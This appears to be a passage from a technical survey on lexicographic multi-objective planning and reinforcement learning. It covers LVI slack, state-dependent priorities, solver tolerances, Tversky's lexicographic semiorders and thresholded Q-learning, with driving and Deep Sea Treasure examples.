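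### Priority orders that depend on the state

LVI can also handle priorities that change during a task, as they do in the self-driving example when the driver becomes tired. Wray and colleagues divide the states into groups, each with its own order of objectives. The planner takes one group at a time and solves the objectives in that group's order, while holding the values of all other states fixed. It repeats this for all the groups until a full round changes the values very little.

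Within one group, repeated updates always converge to a single solution. Each update shrinks the largest difference between any two candidate value functions to at most γ times its previous size, because both use the same fixed values outside the group.

This argument doesn't extend to several groups, because the fixed values change from one round to the next. To prove convergence, Wray and colleagues assume "proper partitions", meaning that the group causing the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. This assumption can hold, for example, in problems with a goal, where the values in the group without the goal depend on those in the group that contains it. In the driving model, drivers go from alert to tired but not back, so the planner can settle the tired states first.

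A small example shows what can go wrong otherwise. It has two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9 and no slack. Objective 1 comes first in A and objective 2 comes first in B.

| Action | Reward on objective 1 | Reward on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 3 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 1 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 0 |

No combination of actions is stable:

- If the agent stays in B, the best action in A is to go there, which is worth 18 on objective 1 against 10 for staying.
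- If the agent goes from A to B, the best action in B is to go back and keep alternating, which is worth 14.2 on objective 2 against 10.
- If the agent goes back from B, the best action in A is to stay, since alternating is worth nothing on objective 1.
- If the agent stays in A, the best action in B is to stay, which leads back to the first case.

LVI's values never converge here. The problem resembles a game between the two states. Wray and colleagues formalize this connection by treating each group of states as a player, and they prove that LVI's policy is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own actions. The game between A and B has no such equilibrium unless the players can randomize.

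Another approach is to solve the whole problem once for each priority order and then, in each state, follow the policy for the order that applies there. This avoids the repeated rounds, but the combined policy can loop without reaching the goal. Suppose a delivery robot puts saving time first on dry floor and avoiding slips first on wet floor, and its shortest route crosses a wet patch. The dry-floor policy sends it straight across, but on the first wet tile the wet-floor policy sends it back to take the long way round. Once it is back on dry floor, the dry-floor policy sends it into the patch again. The robot keeps moving back and forth at the edge of the patch, even though either policy would reach the goal if followed everywhere.

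A planner can detect such loops by placing a reward only at the goal and evaluating the combined policy. If a state's value is zero, the policy cannot reach the goal from there. If the value is positive, the policy can reach the goal but may still fail to.

To repair a loop, the designer ranks the priority orders against each other. The planner keeps the actions in the highest-ranked group of states and runs LVI again for the other states. If wet floor ranks above dry floor, the robot still turns back on the first wet tile. The new dry-floor policy accounts for this, so the robot takes the long way round from the start.

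### The driving experiment

Wray and colleagues tested LVI on road maps of parts of ten US cities. A state consists of the previous and current intersections, whether the driver is tired, and whether the car is driving itself. At each intersection, the planner chooses the next road. If that road's speed limit is at least 30 miles per hour, the planner also chooses whether the car should drive itself. An alert driver becomes tired with probability 0.1.

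The time cost of a road is the driving time in seconds plus 5 seconds for lights, turns and traffic. The fatigue cost is proportional to the time on the road if the driver is tired and driving manually, and is otherwise close to zero. If γ were 0.99, the rule would convert a slack of 10 seconds for the whole trip to 0.1 seconds per intersection.

In an example set north of Boston Common, the policy chooses a fairly direct route while the driver is alert. Once the driver is tired, it chooses a longer route on roads where the car can drive itself. Much of this change comes from the switch in priorities, so the example shows little about the effect of the slack.

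Wray and colleagues mainly measured computing time. They compared LVI with value iteration on a weighted sum of the objectives, because a weighted sum might still be preferable if it were much faster. They also ran LVI on a graphics processor (GPU), which can update many states in parallel. The table gives the times in seconds for five of the ten cities.

| City | States | Weighted sum, ordinary processor | LVI, ordinary processor | LVI, GPU |
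|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| San Francisco | 2,016 | 4,235.8 | 4,685.7 | 159.4 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,595.5 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

On a CPU, LVI took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as the weighted sum across the ten cities. The extra time is modest because LVI runs value iteration once per objective in each group of states. LVI ran about 30 times as fast on a GPU as on the CPU for the three slowest problems, but slightly slower for Chicago, the smallest. The GPU speedup is not evidence of an advantage over weighted sums, since value iteration on a weighted sum could run on a GPU too.

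The experiment shows that LVI is computationally feasible on problems of this size, but not how much of the 10 seconds the policies used or how much an exact planner could have reduced fatigue within the same limit.

### How LVI's policies compare with exact optima

Miura and colleagues later made a comparison of this kind on their three undiscounted test problems. They varied the slack η for LVI and the slack δ for an exact planner, and plotted the resulting expected costs. They set η equal to δ in each comparison, which gives LVI more freedom because it can lose η at every step.

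In a search-and-rescue problem on a 4 × 4 grid, LVI's costs jumped as η increased, while the exact planner traded time for fuel more gradually. At large enough slacks, both planners minimized fuel. The route and engine problem showed a similar pattern.

On the blank racetrack, LVI did not give up any time to improve the other two objectives, but its values for those objectives were not significantly different from the exact planner's. On the other two tracks, the two planners had similar values for every objective, although LVI's fluctuated more.

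The jumps follow from the way LVI works. Its policy can change only when η becomes large enough to keep another action in some state, and it may then take that action every time it is available. Consider again the driver who can take detours of 2, 2 and 3 minutes at three junctions, which remove 4, 4 and 7 points of risk. LVI has only three possible results:

| Local slack η | Time lost | Risk removed |
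|---|---|---|
| below 2 minutes | 0 minutes | 0 points |
| 2 minutes or more, but below 3 | 4 minutes | 8 points |
| 3 minutes or more | 7 minutes | 15 points |

With a total slack of 4 minutes, the safe local slack is 4/3 minutes for each junction, which rules out every detour. A local slack of 2 minutes gives the best deterministic policy here, but the algorithm does not guarantee this. With a local slack of 3 minutes, the driver exceeds the total slack by 3 minutes. An exact planner that can randomize has no such gaps, and removes 2.3 points for a slack of 1 minute, 9 points for 4 minutes, and intermediate amounts in between.

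Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein concluded in 2015 that LVI lacks strong guarantees but performs well in practice. The racetrack results are broadly consistent with that, since the values were often close. The jumps matter more to a designer who adjusts η by trial and error, because a small increase may do nothing or change the policy completely. However, once LVI has produced a policy, the planner can easily compute its actual total on every objective and reject it if the loss is too large.

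### When the agent cannot observe the state

*Multi-Objective POMDPs with Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray and Zilberstein, 2015) extends LVI to partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the agent receives imperfect observations of the state. For example, a car's sensors may only suggest that a driver is tired. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and uses it to choose actions.

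The deletion rule is the same, with beliefs in place of states. An action stays available at a belief if its value there is within η of the best. The losses add up as before, so η = (1 − γ)δ still keeps the total loss within δ. Wray and Zilberstein used one priority order for all beliefs, which avoids the assumption about groups of states.

Exact value iteration is usually impractical for POMDPs because there are infinitely many beliefs. Point-based methods update the values only at a finite sample of them. The resulting errors can make a bad action look acceptable, so Wray and Zilberstein reduce the local slack to compensate:

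η = max{0, (1 − γ)δ − D(Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ)/(1 − γ)}

Rₘₐₓ and Rₘᵢₙ are the highest and lowest immediate rewards for the objective. D is the greatest distance from any possible belief to the nearest sampled one, where the distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities.

The correction is often larger than the slack. With δ = 10, γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 10, the uncorrected slack is 1 and the correction is 100D, so η = 0 once D reaches 0.01 and the planner returns to the strict order. With γ = 0.99, this happens at D = 0.0001. In general, some slack remains only if D is smaller than (1 − γ)²δ/(Rₘₐₓ − Rₘᵢₙ).

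Computing D exactly requires a linear program, so Wray and Zilberstein use an estimate based only on the sampled beliefs. They note that this estimate never exceeds D, so the resulting η is at least as large as the safe one. This gives the planner more flexibility, but the proof no longer guarantees that the loss stays within δ.

They tested the point-based method on the same driving problem, with a sensor that identifies the driver's condition correctly 75% of the time. The sample contained an average of 2.5 beliefs per state, or five beliefs about tiredness for each combination of location and driving mode, both of which are always observed. Five evenly spaced probabilities would give a D of 0.25, which is far too coarse for the guarantee in the example above.

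In the eight cities where they timed both versions, the GPU was 195 to 585 times as fast as the ordinary processor. They multiplied the ordinary processor's times by 50 because it planned only 10 steps ahead, while the GPU planned 500. The two programs also stored their data differently, which may explain part of the difference. They reported each city's travel time and the value of the second objective with slack but not without it, so the benefit of the slack is unclear.

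### When the worst step determines the cost

Local slack can also accumulate when the first objective is not a sum. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) adapts LVI to problems where one cost is the total over a trip and another is the highest cost of any single step. The highest-step cost suits a robot for which one very narrow gap could ruin the whole trip.

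With a worst-step cost, the best action depends on the highest cost so far. Entering a cell with a cost of 30 raises the worst-step cost for a robot whose highest cost so far is 20, but not for one that has already crossed a cell with a cost of 90. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the highest cost so far to the state.

The robot may also have no reason to reach the goal. Once it has taken a step that costs 30, it can circle forever among cells that cost 30 or less without increasing its worst-step cost, and reaching the goal might require a step that costs more. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues limit the number of steps and add a large penalty if the robot has not arrived within the limit. In their first gridworld, the limit is 200 steps and the penalty is 1,000,000. Most cells cost 20, and the robot, which has to pass through a gateway costing either 30 or 90, chooses the one that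 costs 30.

Their version of LVI keeps every action within ε of the best and uses the same ε for every objective. Because many routes have the same worst step, the second objective often affects the choice even when ε is zero. A positive ε allows the expected worst-step cost to rise by up to ε at each step, and later losses are not discounted, so the total could reach 200ε over 200 steps. An ε of 0.1 would permit a loss of up to 20, a third of the difference between the two gateways. To keep the total below 1, ε would have to be less than 0.005.

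## How tolerances interact across priority levels

Small losses can build up from one priority level to the next as well as over time, depending on the reference point used to measure each level's slack.

### Fixed and moving reference points

Suppose a driver ranks four objectives in the order time, risk, fuel and tolls. The fastest route takes 25 minutes and the slack on time is 3 minutes. Under global slack, every later step keeps the limit of 28 minutes, so the three lower objectives share a single allowance of 3 minutes. Adding more objectives would not increase it.

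If each step measures the slack from the route that the previous step chose, the risk step may choose a 28-minute route, the fuel step a 31-minute route and the toll step a 34-minute route. The driver then loses 9 minutes, three times the stated slack. With k objectives and a moving reference point, objective i can lose up to (k − i)δᵢ. The loss is this large only if every lower-priority objective gains from the extra time, but the procedure does not prevent this.

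A designer can create a moving reference point by accident, for example by adding objectives to a working system one at a time and treating its current performance as the new baseline each time. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) describes a car buyer whose reference point moves in this way. The buyer starts with the simplest model at $2,089 and agrees to power steering, which raises the price to $2,167. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 also seem cheap next to the price of the car. After several more additions, the price reaches $2,593 and the buyer realizes that the extras are not worth $504. If the buyer had set a limit of $100 above the price of the simplest model, they could have added the power steering but not the radio as well.

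Lexicographic value iteration (LVI) compares actions on the first objective only once, so its reference point is fixed. Its bound of η₁/(1 − γ) on that objective's loss therefore holds for any number of priority levels.

### What optimization solvers do

Several general-purpose solvers that accept objectives in priority order also measure each tolerance from a fixed value. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives* gives the example of a first objective with a best value of 100 and a tolerance of 20. If the solver is minimizing, the next pass can choose any solution that keeps this objective at 120 or less. Each later pass keeps the limits on all higher-priority objectives. IBM's *Specifying multiple objective problems* defines the tolerance in CPLEX as the amount by which the final solution may deviate from the objective's optimal value. According to HiGHS's *Further features*, that solver adds a constraint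 after each pass and keeps it for the remaining passes.

Gurobi and HiGHS both let a user state a tolerance as an amount, a percentage or both, but they combine the two differently, which can change the result. For a best cost of 100 and tolerances of 20 and 10%, Gurobi applies the looser limit of 120 and HiGHS the tighter one of 110. Setting the percentage to zero in HiGHS therefore leaves no slack, whatever the amount. To switch off the percentage tolerance, the user has to enter a negative value.

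Gurobi also adds the solver's permitted error to the best cost before applying the tolerance. If the best cost is 100 and the user lets the solver stop within 5% of the optimum, a tolerance of 20 allows a cost of 105 + 20 = 125. Objectives with the same priority share one tolerance on their weighted sum, so one can worsen by more than the tolerance if another improves.

In Gurobi and CPLEX, these limits apply only to mixed-integer programs (MIPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Finding a deterministic policy can be written as a MIP with a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. IBM's *Solving multiple objective problems* explains that for ordinary linear programs, CPLEX uses a different method, which is typically faster but in which the tolerance has a different meaning. Gurobi does the same.

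The method relies on reduced costs. When a variable is zero in the optimal solution, its reduced cost is how much the objective worsens per unit increase in that variable. After each pass, the solver fixes every variable whose reduced cost exceeds the tolerance and leaves the others free. The tolerance therefore limits the rate of loss but not the total loss.

In *Apparent bug using degradation in hierarchical multi objectives*, a post on Gurobi's support forum, Luiz gives an example with two objectives. The first is to minimize x + y, where 2x + y must be at least 10 and both variables lie between 0 and 50. The second is to minimize x. The best solution for the first objective is x = 5 and y = 0, which gives x + y = 5. With a tolerance of 1, Luiz expected x = 4 and y = 2, which gives x + y = 6, but the solver returned x = 0 and y = 10, which gives x + y = 10.

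Raising y by 1 allows x to fall by 0.5, so the total rises by 0.5, which is y's reduced cost. Because this is below the tolerance of 1, the solver left y free, and the second pass raised it by 10 units. With any tolerance below 0.5, the solver would have fixed y at zero and the total would have stayed at 5. No tolerance produces the solution that Luiz expected. Gurobi warns that users cannot work out the possible loss from the tolerance. It suggests adding a dummy binary variable to turn the problem into a mixed-integer program (MIP), but this makes it much slower to solve.

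The exact method for global slack solves a linear program at each step. If every state has some chance of being the start state, the reduced cost of x(s, a) for objective 1 is exactly V₁(s) − Q₁(s, a), the loss from taking action a once in state s. A solver that fixes variables by reduced cost therefore deletes the same actions as LVI, so a designer who enters δ as the tolerance gets local slack instead of global slack. Explicit slack constraints in the linear program avoid this.

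### When more slack leaves a lower objective worse off

Even with a fixed reference point, the slack at one level affects the limits at the next. The reference point for objective 2 is V₂*, the best value that the slack on objective 1 allows. More slack on objective 1 can raise V₂*, which tightens the limit on objective 2 and leaves less room for objective 3.

Suppose an agent can randomize among three options, whose values on the three objectives are a = (10, 0, 5), b = (9, 4, 0) and c = (9, 3, 2). The slack on objective 2 is fixed at δ₂ = 1.

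| δ₁ | V₂* | Lower limit on objective 2 | Final policy | Final values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | a | (10, 0, 5) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | a with probability 2/3, c with probability 1/3 | (9.67, 1, 4) |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | c | (9, 3, 2) |

With no slack on objective 1, the agent has to choose a, which is also the best option for objective 3. With δ₁ = 0.5, the agent can choose b half the time, so the best value for objective 2 is 2 and the minimum allowed value is 1. The agent loses the least on objective 3 by mixing a with c to reach this minimum, because using c loses 1 unit of objective 3 for each unit gained on objective 2, while using b loses 1.25. With δ₁ = 1, the agent can choose b every time. The minimum for objective 2 rises to 3, and choosing c is the best way to meet it.

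As δ₁ rises from 0 to 1, the value of objective 3 falls from 5 to 2, but the fall begins only at δ₁ = 0.25. Below that, V₂* is less than 1, so the slack on objective 2 covers the whole gain. The agent therefore still chooses action a every time, and no objective's value changes.

The final policy never uses option b, but b determines V₂* and therefore the limit on objective 2. If b were unavailable and δ₁ = 1, V₂* would be 3 and the limit would be 2. The agent would then choose c with probability 2/3 and a otherwise, and objective 3 would have a value of 3 instead of 2.

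Raising both slacks together first lowers the value of objective 3, then raises it. If δ₁ = δ₂ = δ, the value is 5 − 3δ up to δ = 1, where it reaches 2. Beyond that, V₂* cannot rise further, so additional slack only loosens the limit on objective 2. The value of objective 3 is then 1 + δ, which returns to 5 at δ = 4.

Miura and colleagues use this mechanism to explain why values can fluctuate in their racetrack experiments, where they also raised both slacks by the same amount. More slack on time allows a policy with fewer changes of velocity, which tightens the limit on velocity changes when the planner next minimizes entries into unsafe locations. The effect follows from the definition, so it can occur even with an exact planner.

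Raising δᵢ can never lower the best value of the objective immediately below objective i, because it only adds policies to choose from, but it can lower the value of any objective further down. With two objectives, more slack on the first can therefore only help the second. With three or more, a designer who wants to help the lowest objective should first raise the slack on the one just above it.

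### Why a tolerance does not produce a ranking

The definition of slack compares each option with the best one available. A pairwise rule would instead compare two options at a time and choose the one with the higher first value, or the one with the higher second value if their first values differ by no more than the tolerance. Such a rule can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

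Let the options be x = (10, 0), y = (9.5, 1) and z = (9, 2), with a tolerance of 0.5 and no randomization:

- x and y differ by 0.5 on objective 1, which is within the tolerance, so y wins on objective 2.
- y and z also differ by 0.5, so z wins on objective 2.
- x and z differ by 1, which exceeds the tolerance, so x wins on objective 1.

So x beats z, z beats y and y beats x. No scoring system can reproduce these results, because x would need a higher score than z, z than y, and y than x. The strict lexicographic order has no such cycles, and neither does a threshold, because it caps each option's value without reference to the others.

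Because of this cycle, any search that keeps the best option found so far and replaces it when a new one beats it will end with whichever option it considers last. If it compares x with y first, y wins and then loses to z. Similarly, it ends with x if it starts with y and z, and with y if it starts with x and z. A search that ends with z also loses 1 unit on objective 1, twice the tolerance, because it measures the tolerance from the current best option, which changes during the search.

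Measuring the tolerance from the best available option avoids this. The highest first value among the three is 10, so x and y are within the tolerance, and the agent chooses y for its higher second value. The order of comparison no longer matters, but removing an option that the agent would not choose can now change its choice. Without x, the highest first value is 9.5, which brings z within the tolerance, and the agent switches from y to z. Letting the agent randomize doesn't remove this effect. With all three options, the best it can do is still (9.5, 1), and without x it can still choose z.

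The same thing can happen to the driver who has a slack of 3 minutes and takes the ring road (27 minutes, risk score 1). Suppose a lake road takes 29 minutes and has a risk score of 0.5. While the 25-minute motorway is open, the limit is 28 minutes and the driver stays on the ring road. If the motorway closes, the ring road becomes the fastest route, so the limit rises to 30 minutes and the driver takes the lake road.

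The choice can reasonably depend on what is achievable, because slack is the amount of the achievable result that the agent may give up. But this dependence makes behaviour harder to predict. In an MDP the menu is the set of all policies, so a new action in a single state can raise V₁* and rule out the policy that the agent was following, even if the agent never uses the new action. The effect of option b in the three-objective example is also menu dependence, but one priority level lower.

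A smoother tolerance would not generally remove the cycles. Tversky analysed a broad class of rules that subtract the second option's value from the first's on each objective, apply an increasing function that determines how much the difference counts, and add up the results. The first option is preferred if the total is positive. If every function is linear, the rule compares weighted sums of the objectives' values, measured on suitable scales. A strict tolerance is a limiting case in which small differences on one objective are ignored.

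Some rules compare two options by applying a function to their difference on each objective and adding the results. Tversky proved that with three or more objectives, such a rule is free of cycles only if every function is linear. With two, the functions must be identical apart from a change of units. A rule of this kind for three objectives therefore has a cycle if it gives small differences less than their proportional weight, however gradually. The theorem doesn't apply to the strict lexicographic order or the capped order, because neither adds up differences in this way.

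### Semiorders and human choice

Economists and psychologists studied such tolerances long before they appeared in MDPs. Standard utility theory assumes that indifference is transitive, so a person who is indifferent between x and y and between y and z is also indifferent between x and z. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) drops this assumption because people cannot perceive differences in utility perfectly. For example, suppose there are 401 cups of coffee in a row. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but many people clearly prefer the first to the last.

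In a semiorder, a person prefers x to y only if the utility of x is higher by more than a fixed margin. Indifference is not transitive, but strict preference is, because if x exceeds y and y exceeds z by more than the margin, x also exceeds z by more than the margin. A tolerance on a single objective therefore creates no cycles. Cycles can arise when a second objective decides between options that are nearly equal on the first. Tversky called this combined rule a lexicographic semiorder.

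In his example, an employer cares far more about intelligence than experience. Because test scores are not perfectly reliable, the employer ignores differences of up to 3 IQ points and chooses the more experienced candidate when two scores are that close. This is a sensible response to noise, and the same reasoning applies to an agent whose Q values are estimates. But if the employer compares candidates in pairs, the final choice can depend on the order of the comparisons.

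Tversky tested whether people behave this way, using five gambles. The first offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00. Each subsequent gamble raised the chance by 1/24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. People saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a shaded part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were adjacent in the series and the better chance when they were far apart.

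Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They returned for five weekly sessions and faced each pair of gambles 20 times in all. Since people do not always repeat their choices, he counted a preference only if someone chose one gamble over the other more than half the time.

Six of the eight participants had cyclic preferences by this measure, all in the predicted direction. For five of them, a statistical test rejected transitivity at the 5% level. The first participant chose each gamble over the next between 75% and 85% of the time, but chose the first gamble over the last only 15% of the time. Another participant described using exactly this rule and, when asked whether it could lead to cycles, replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

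Fewer students met the screening criterion when the spacing of the options changed. In a separate session with 36 other students, 13 met it with the original gambles, six when Tversky doubled the gaps in probability, and eight when he reduced the gaps between the prizes.

A second experiment used profiles of college applicants, with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told 36 students that intellectual ability mattered most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He selected 15 who seemed to use a tolerance, estimated its size for each, and gave them five new profiles. Neighbouring profiles differed by less than the tolerance on intellectual ability, and the most distant ones differed by more. Cycles appeared in 30.7% of all sets of three profiles. The best-fitting transitive model predicted 19.9% from random variation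 alone, and the lexicographic semiorder predicted 30.2%.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, write that Tversky's finding of intransitive preferences remained controversial because his analysis did not allow each participant to have a different true preference order. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reconsider his data and argue that unambiguous evidence of such preferences is lacking.

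Majority choices can form a cycle even if a person is consistent at every moment. Suppose someone switches at random among three rankings, using each a third of the time: x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Two-thirds of the time, this person chooses x over y, and the same is true of y over z and z over x.

Birnbaum (2010) also found that few people's choices between gambles fit any lexicographic semiorder. Tversky's samples were selective, and he wrote that he was testing whether reliable cycles could be produced, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. This dispute is about how people choose, so it doesn't affect the result for an agent programmed with the pairwise rule, which will have cycles whenever its options are spaced like x, y and z.

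Such an agent can lose money to anyone who notices its preferences. If it holds x, it will pay a little to swap x for y, a little more to swap y for z, and more again to get x back. Tversky accepted this standard argument for transitivity but doubted that the behaviour was necessarily irrational. Comparing options one attribute at a time saves effort and often gives nearly the right answer. He noted that people who use such shortcuts implicitly assume that the world is not designed to exploit them, although he had designed his experiments to do so.

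## Thresholds on objectives and Q-learning with thresholds

A threshold avoids the cycles and menu effects of slack. But in Q-learning, checking each action's estimated value against a fixed target causes failures even in tasks with no randomness, because the target applies to the whole task while the estimate covers only the rewards still to come.

### The capped order

Thresholded lexicographic ordering (TLO) ranks value vectors by replacing every value vᵢ except the last with min(vᵢ, τᵢ), where τᵢ is the threshold for objective i, and then comparing the resulting vectors in the strict lexicographic order. The last objective has no threshold, so more of it is always better.

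The vectors x = (10, 0), y = (9.5, 1) and z = (9, 2) formed a cycle earlier under a pairwise tolerance of 0.5. With a threshold of 9.5, their first values become 9.5, 9.5 and 9, so y ranks above x and x above z. With a threshold of 9, all three tie on the first objective and z ranks highest. TLO cannot produce a cycle, because it applies the strict lexicographic order to the capped vectors.

Some authors use the word "threshold" for a tolerance between options, so a claim that thresholded preferences are intransitive may not be about TLO. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, place u above v if, after capping, u is better at some position and at least as good at every earlier one. This gives the same ranking as comparing the capped vectors at the first position where they differ, because if u is strictly better at an earlier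 position, that position already settles the comparison.

Tercan (2022), in *Solving MDPs with Thresholded Lexicographic Ordering Using Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a total order, which is correct if vectors that differ only above a threshold count as tied. For example, with τ₁ = 10, neither (12, 3) nor (15, 3) ranks above the other.

TLO still violates continuity. In the earlier example, p was a 30-minute trip with no risk, q a 30-minute trip with a risk score of 5, and r a 31-minute trip with no risk. With a threshold of 30 minutes, any chance of r makes a mixture of p and r worse than q, just as under the strict order. With a threshold of 30.5 minutes, the mixture is better than q if the chance of r is at most a half, and worse otherwise. With either threshold, no mixture is exactly as good as q. With two objectives, continuity holds among options that all meet the threshold, since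 only the second objective then matters.

Unlike the strict order, TLO also violates independence. Suppose the threshold is 30 minutes. The ring road (27 minutes, risk score 1) and the motorway (25 minutes, risk score 5) both meet it, so the driver prefers the ring road for its lower risk. Now suppose both roads are closed on half of all days, and the driver has to take a 35-minute diversion. A plan to use the ring road on the other days then takes 31 minutes on average, while a plan to use the motorway takes 30. Only the motorway plan meets the threshold, so the possibility of a diversion reverses the driver's preference.

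Time already spent has the same effect. If the driver loses 4 minutes before reaching the junction, the total is 31 minutes by the ring road and 29 by the motorway, so the driver should take the motorway. Under a weighted sum or the strict order, the delay can't change which route ranks higher, because it adds the same amount to both.

A planner that knows the transition probabilities can avoid the problem by comparing whole policies. Tercan and Prabhu describe how to do this with a series of constrained MDPs. The planner adds the thresholds in priority order for as long as some policy meets them all. If it can add every threshold, it maximizes the last objective within those bounds. Otherwise, it maximizes the first objective whose threshold it could not add. As with global slack, the best policy may have to randomize.

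### How thresholded Q-learning works

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning (TLQ) needs no model and compares actions one state at a time. The agent keeps a separate table of values Qᵢ(s, a) for each objective and repeats three steps:

1. **Choose an action.** With a small probability, the agent picks one at random to explore. Otherwise, it starts with all the actions and goes through the objectives in order, keeping only the acceptable actions each time. For the last objective, it takes the remaining action with the highest value.
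2. **Act.** The agent observes the next state s′ and one reward for each objective.
3. **Update every table.** The agent applies the usual Q-learning update to each Qᵢ(s, a), but in s′ it considers only actions that are acceptable for the higher objectives.

An action is acceptable for objective i if its capped value, min(τᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a)), is the highest among the actions still available. If any actions reach the threshold, the agent keeps all of them. If none does, it keeps only those with the highest Qᵢ(s, a), as under the strict lexicographic order.

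The restriction in step 3 stops the agent from valuing a lower objective as if it could take actions that a higher objective rules out. *gTLO* (2022) describes a simpler update that learns each objective independently. Each objective's values are then those of an agent that pursues that objective alone from the next step onwards.

### Capped and uncapped values

The tables can hold either capped or uncapped values. Gabor and colleagues store capped values. If Aᵢ(s) is the set of actions that are acceptable for all the objectives above i, their update is:

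Qᵢ(s, a) = min(τᵢ, Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′)]), with a′ ranging over Aᵢ(s′)

The correct capped value would use the uncapped value of s′ and apply the cap only at the end. Capping the value of s′ first can make the result too low but never too high. For example, let τ = 10 and γ = 0.9, and suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 12. The action is worth 10.8, which meets the threshold, but the table holds 10 for the next state, so the update gives 9. A policy that reaches the threshold in this calculation does meet it, but other policies that meet it can appear to fall short.

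Gabor and colleagues proved that repeating the exact update leads to a single solution, though this solution doesn't always match the true capped values. The values for objective 1 settle first, which fixes the acceptable actions for objective 2, and so on for each later objective.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) identifies two further errors that arise when a neural network estimates the values from samples. The first comes from capping each sample at the threshold before averaging. If the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20, the average is 10, which meets a threshold of 10. Capping each sample at 10 first gives 0 and 10, which average only 5.

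The second comes from errors in the network's estimates. The cap cuts off estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. Suppose a collision gives a reward of −1, the threshold is −0.2 and γ is 0.99. In a safe state, every safe action should have a capped value of −0.2. If the network underestimates the next state's value by more than about 0.002, the update also puts the current action's value below the threshold. This margin of error shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

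Li and Czarnecki therefore store uncapped values and relax the objective only when the agent selects an action. Because the network's values may be inaccurate, they also replace the fixed threshold with a local slack. They describe the result as essentially the Q-learning version of lexicographic value iteration (LVI), and it has the same bound on the total loss, η/(1 − γ). The method is still called thresholded Q-learning.

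They also warn that with fixed thresholds, choosing an acceptable action in every state does not guarantee a policy that meets the threshold. The policy can be arbitrarily bad even when another policy meets the threshold from every state. They consider the original method suitable only for tasks that tolerate small local errors.

### The urban-driving experiment

Li and Czarnecki tested their version in a traffic simulator, at a four-way intersection between a major and a minor road. The car could keep its speed, brake or accelerate at one of three strengths, or change lanes, and it took into account up to 32 nearby vehicles. It had four objectives, in this order:

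1. **Valid lane changes:** a fixed rule excluded impossible ones.
2. **Safety:** the reward was −1 for a collision, or if the time to a collision was below 3 seconds and still falling.
3. **Traffic rules:** the reward was −1 for failing to yield, −0.02 for failing to proceed with right of way, and as low as −1 for being in the wrong lane.
4. **Speed and comfort:** a fixed rule favoured accelerating up to the speed limit without extreme actions.

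Li and Czarnecki set the slack to 0.2 for both learned objectives during training, then adjusted the safety slack by hand before testing. They compared a single network trained on a weighted sum of the rewards with two systems that used slack, the second of which also estimated the danger from each nearby vehicle separately. The table shows violation rates over 1,000 random test episodes.

| System | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turning violations |
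|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Slack | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Slack, with separate estimates for each vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The third system reached a good policy within 500,000 training steps, while the second needed 3 million. The third system also drove on a ring road without further training, colliding in 3.5% of episodes and failing to yield in 0.4%.

The results support splitting the task into ordered objectives but do not isolate the effect of slack. The two better systems also had fixed rules for two of the objectives and a separate network for each of the others, and the experiment included no system with zero slack. Li and Czarnecki tried several weightings for the first system without significant improvement, though they acknowledge that a good one might exist.

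The loss bound provides little assurance of safety here. With γ = 0.99, a slack of 0.2 at every step allows a total loss of up to 20, while the penalty for a collision is 1.

### Deep Sea Treasure and concave fronts

The clearest success for TLQ with fixed thresholds comes from experiments by Vamplew and colleagues in 2011. One of their tasks was Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine searches a grid for treasure. The first objective is the value of the treasure and the second is to finish in as few steps as possible.

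A version with three treasures shows why weighted sums work poorly on this task. Suppose the treasures are worth 1, 50 and 124, and are 1, 14 and 19 steps away. If each step subtracts w, the totals are 1 − w, 50 − 14w and 124 − 19w. The middle treasure has a higher total than the nearest one only if w is below about 3.8, and a higher total than the furthest one only if w is above 14.8. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the middle treasure never has the highest weighted sum.

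The three treasures form a Pareto front, a set of options in which improving one objective always means doing worse on another. The front is concave at the middle treasure, because a straight line between the other two would give a value of about 90 at 14 steps, well above the middle treasure's 50. A threshold of τ₁ = 50 can still select the middle treasure, because it then ties with the furthest one on the first objective and is closer to the submarine.

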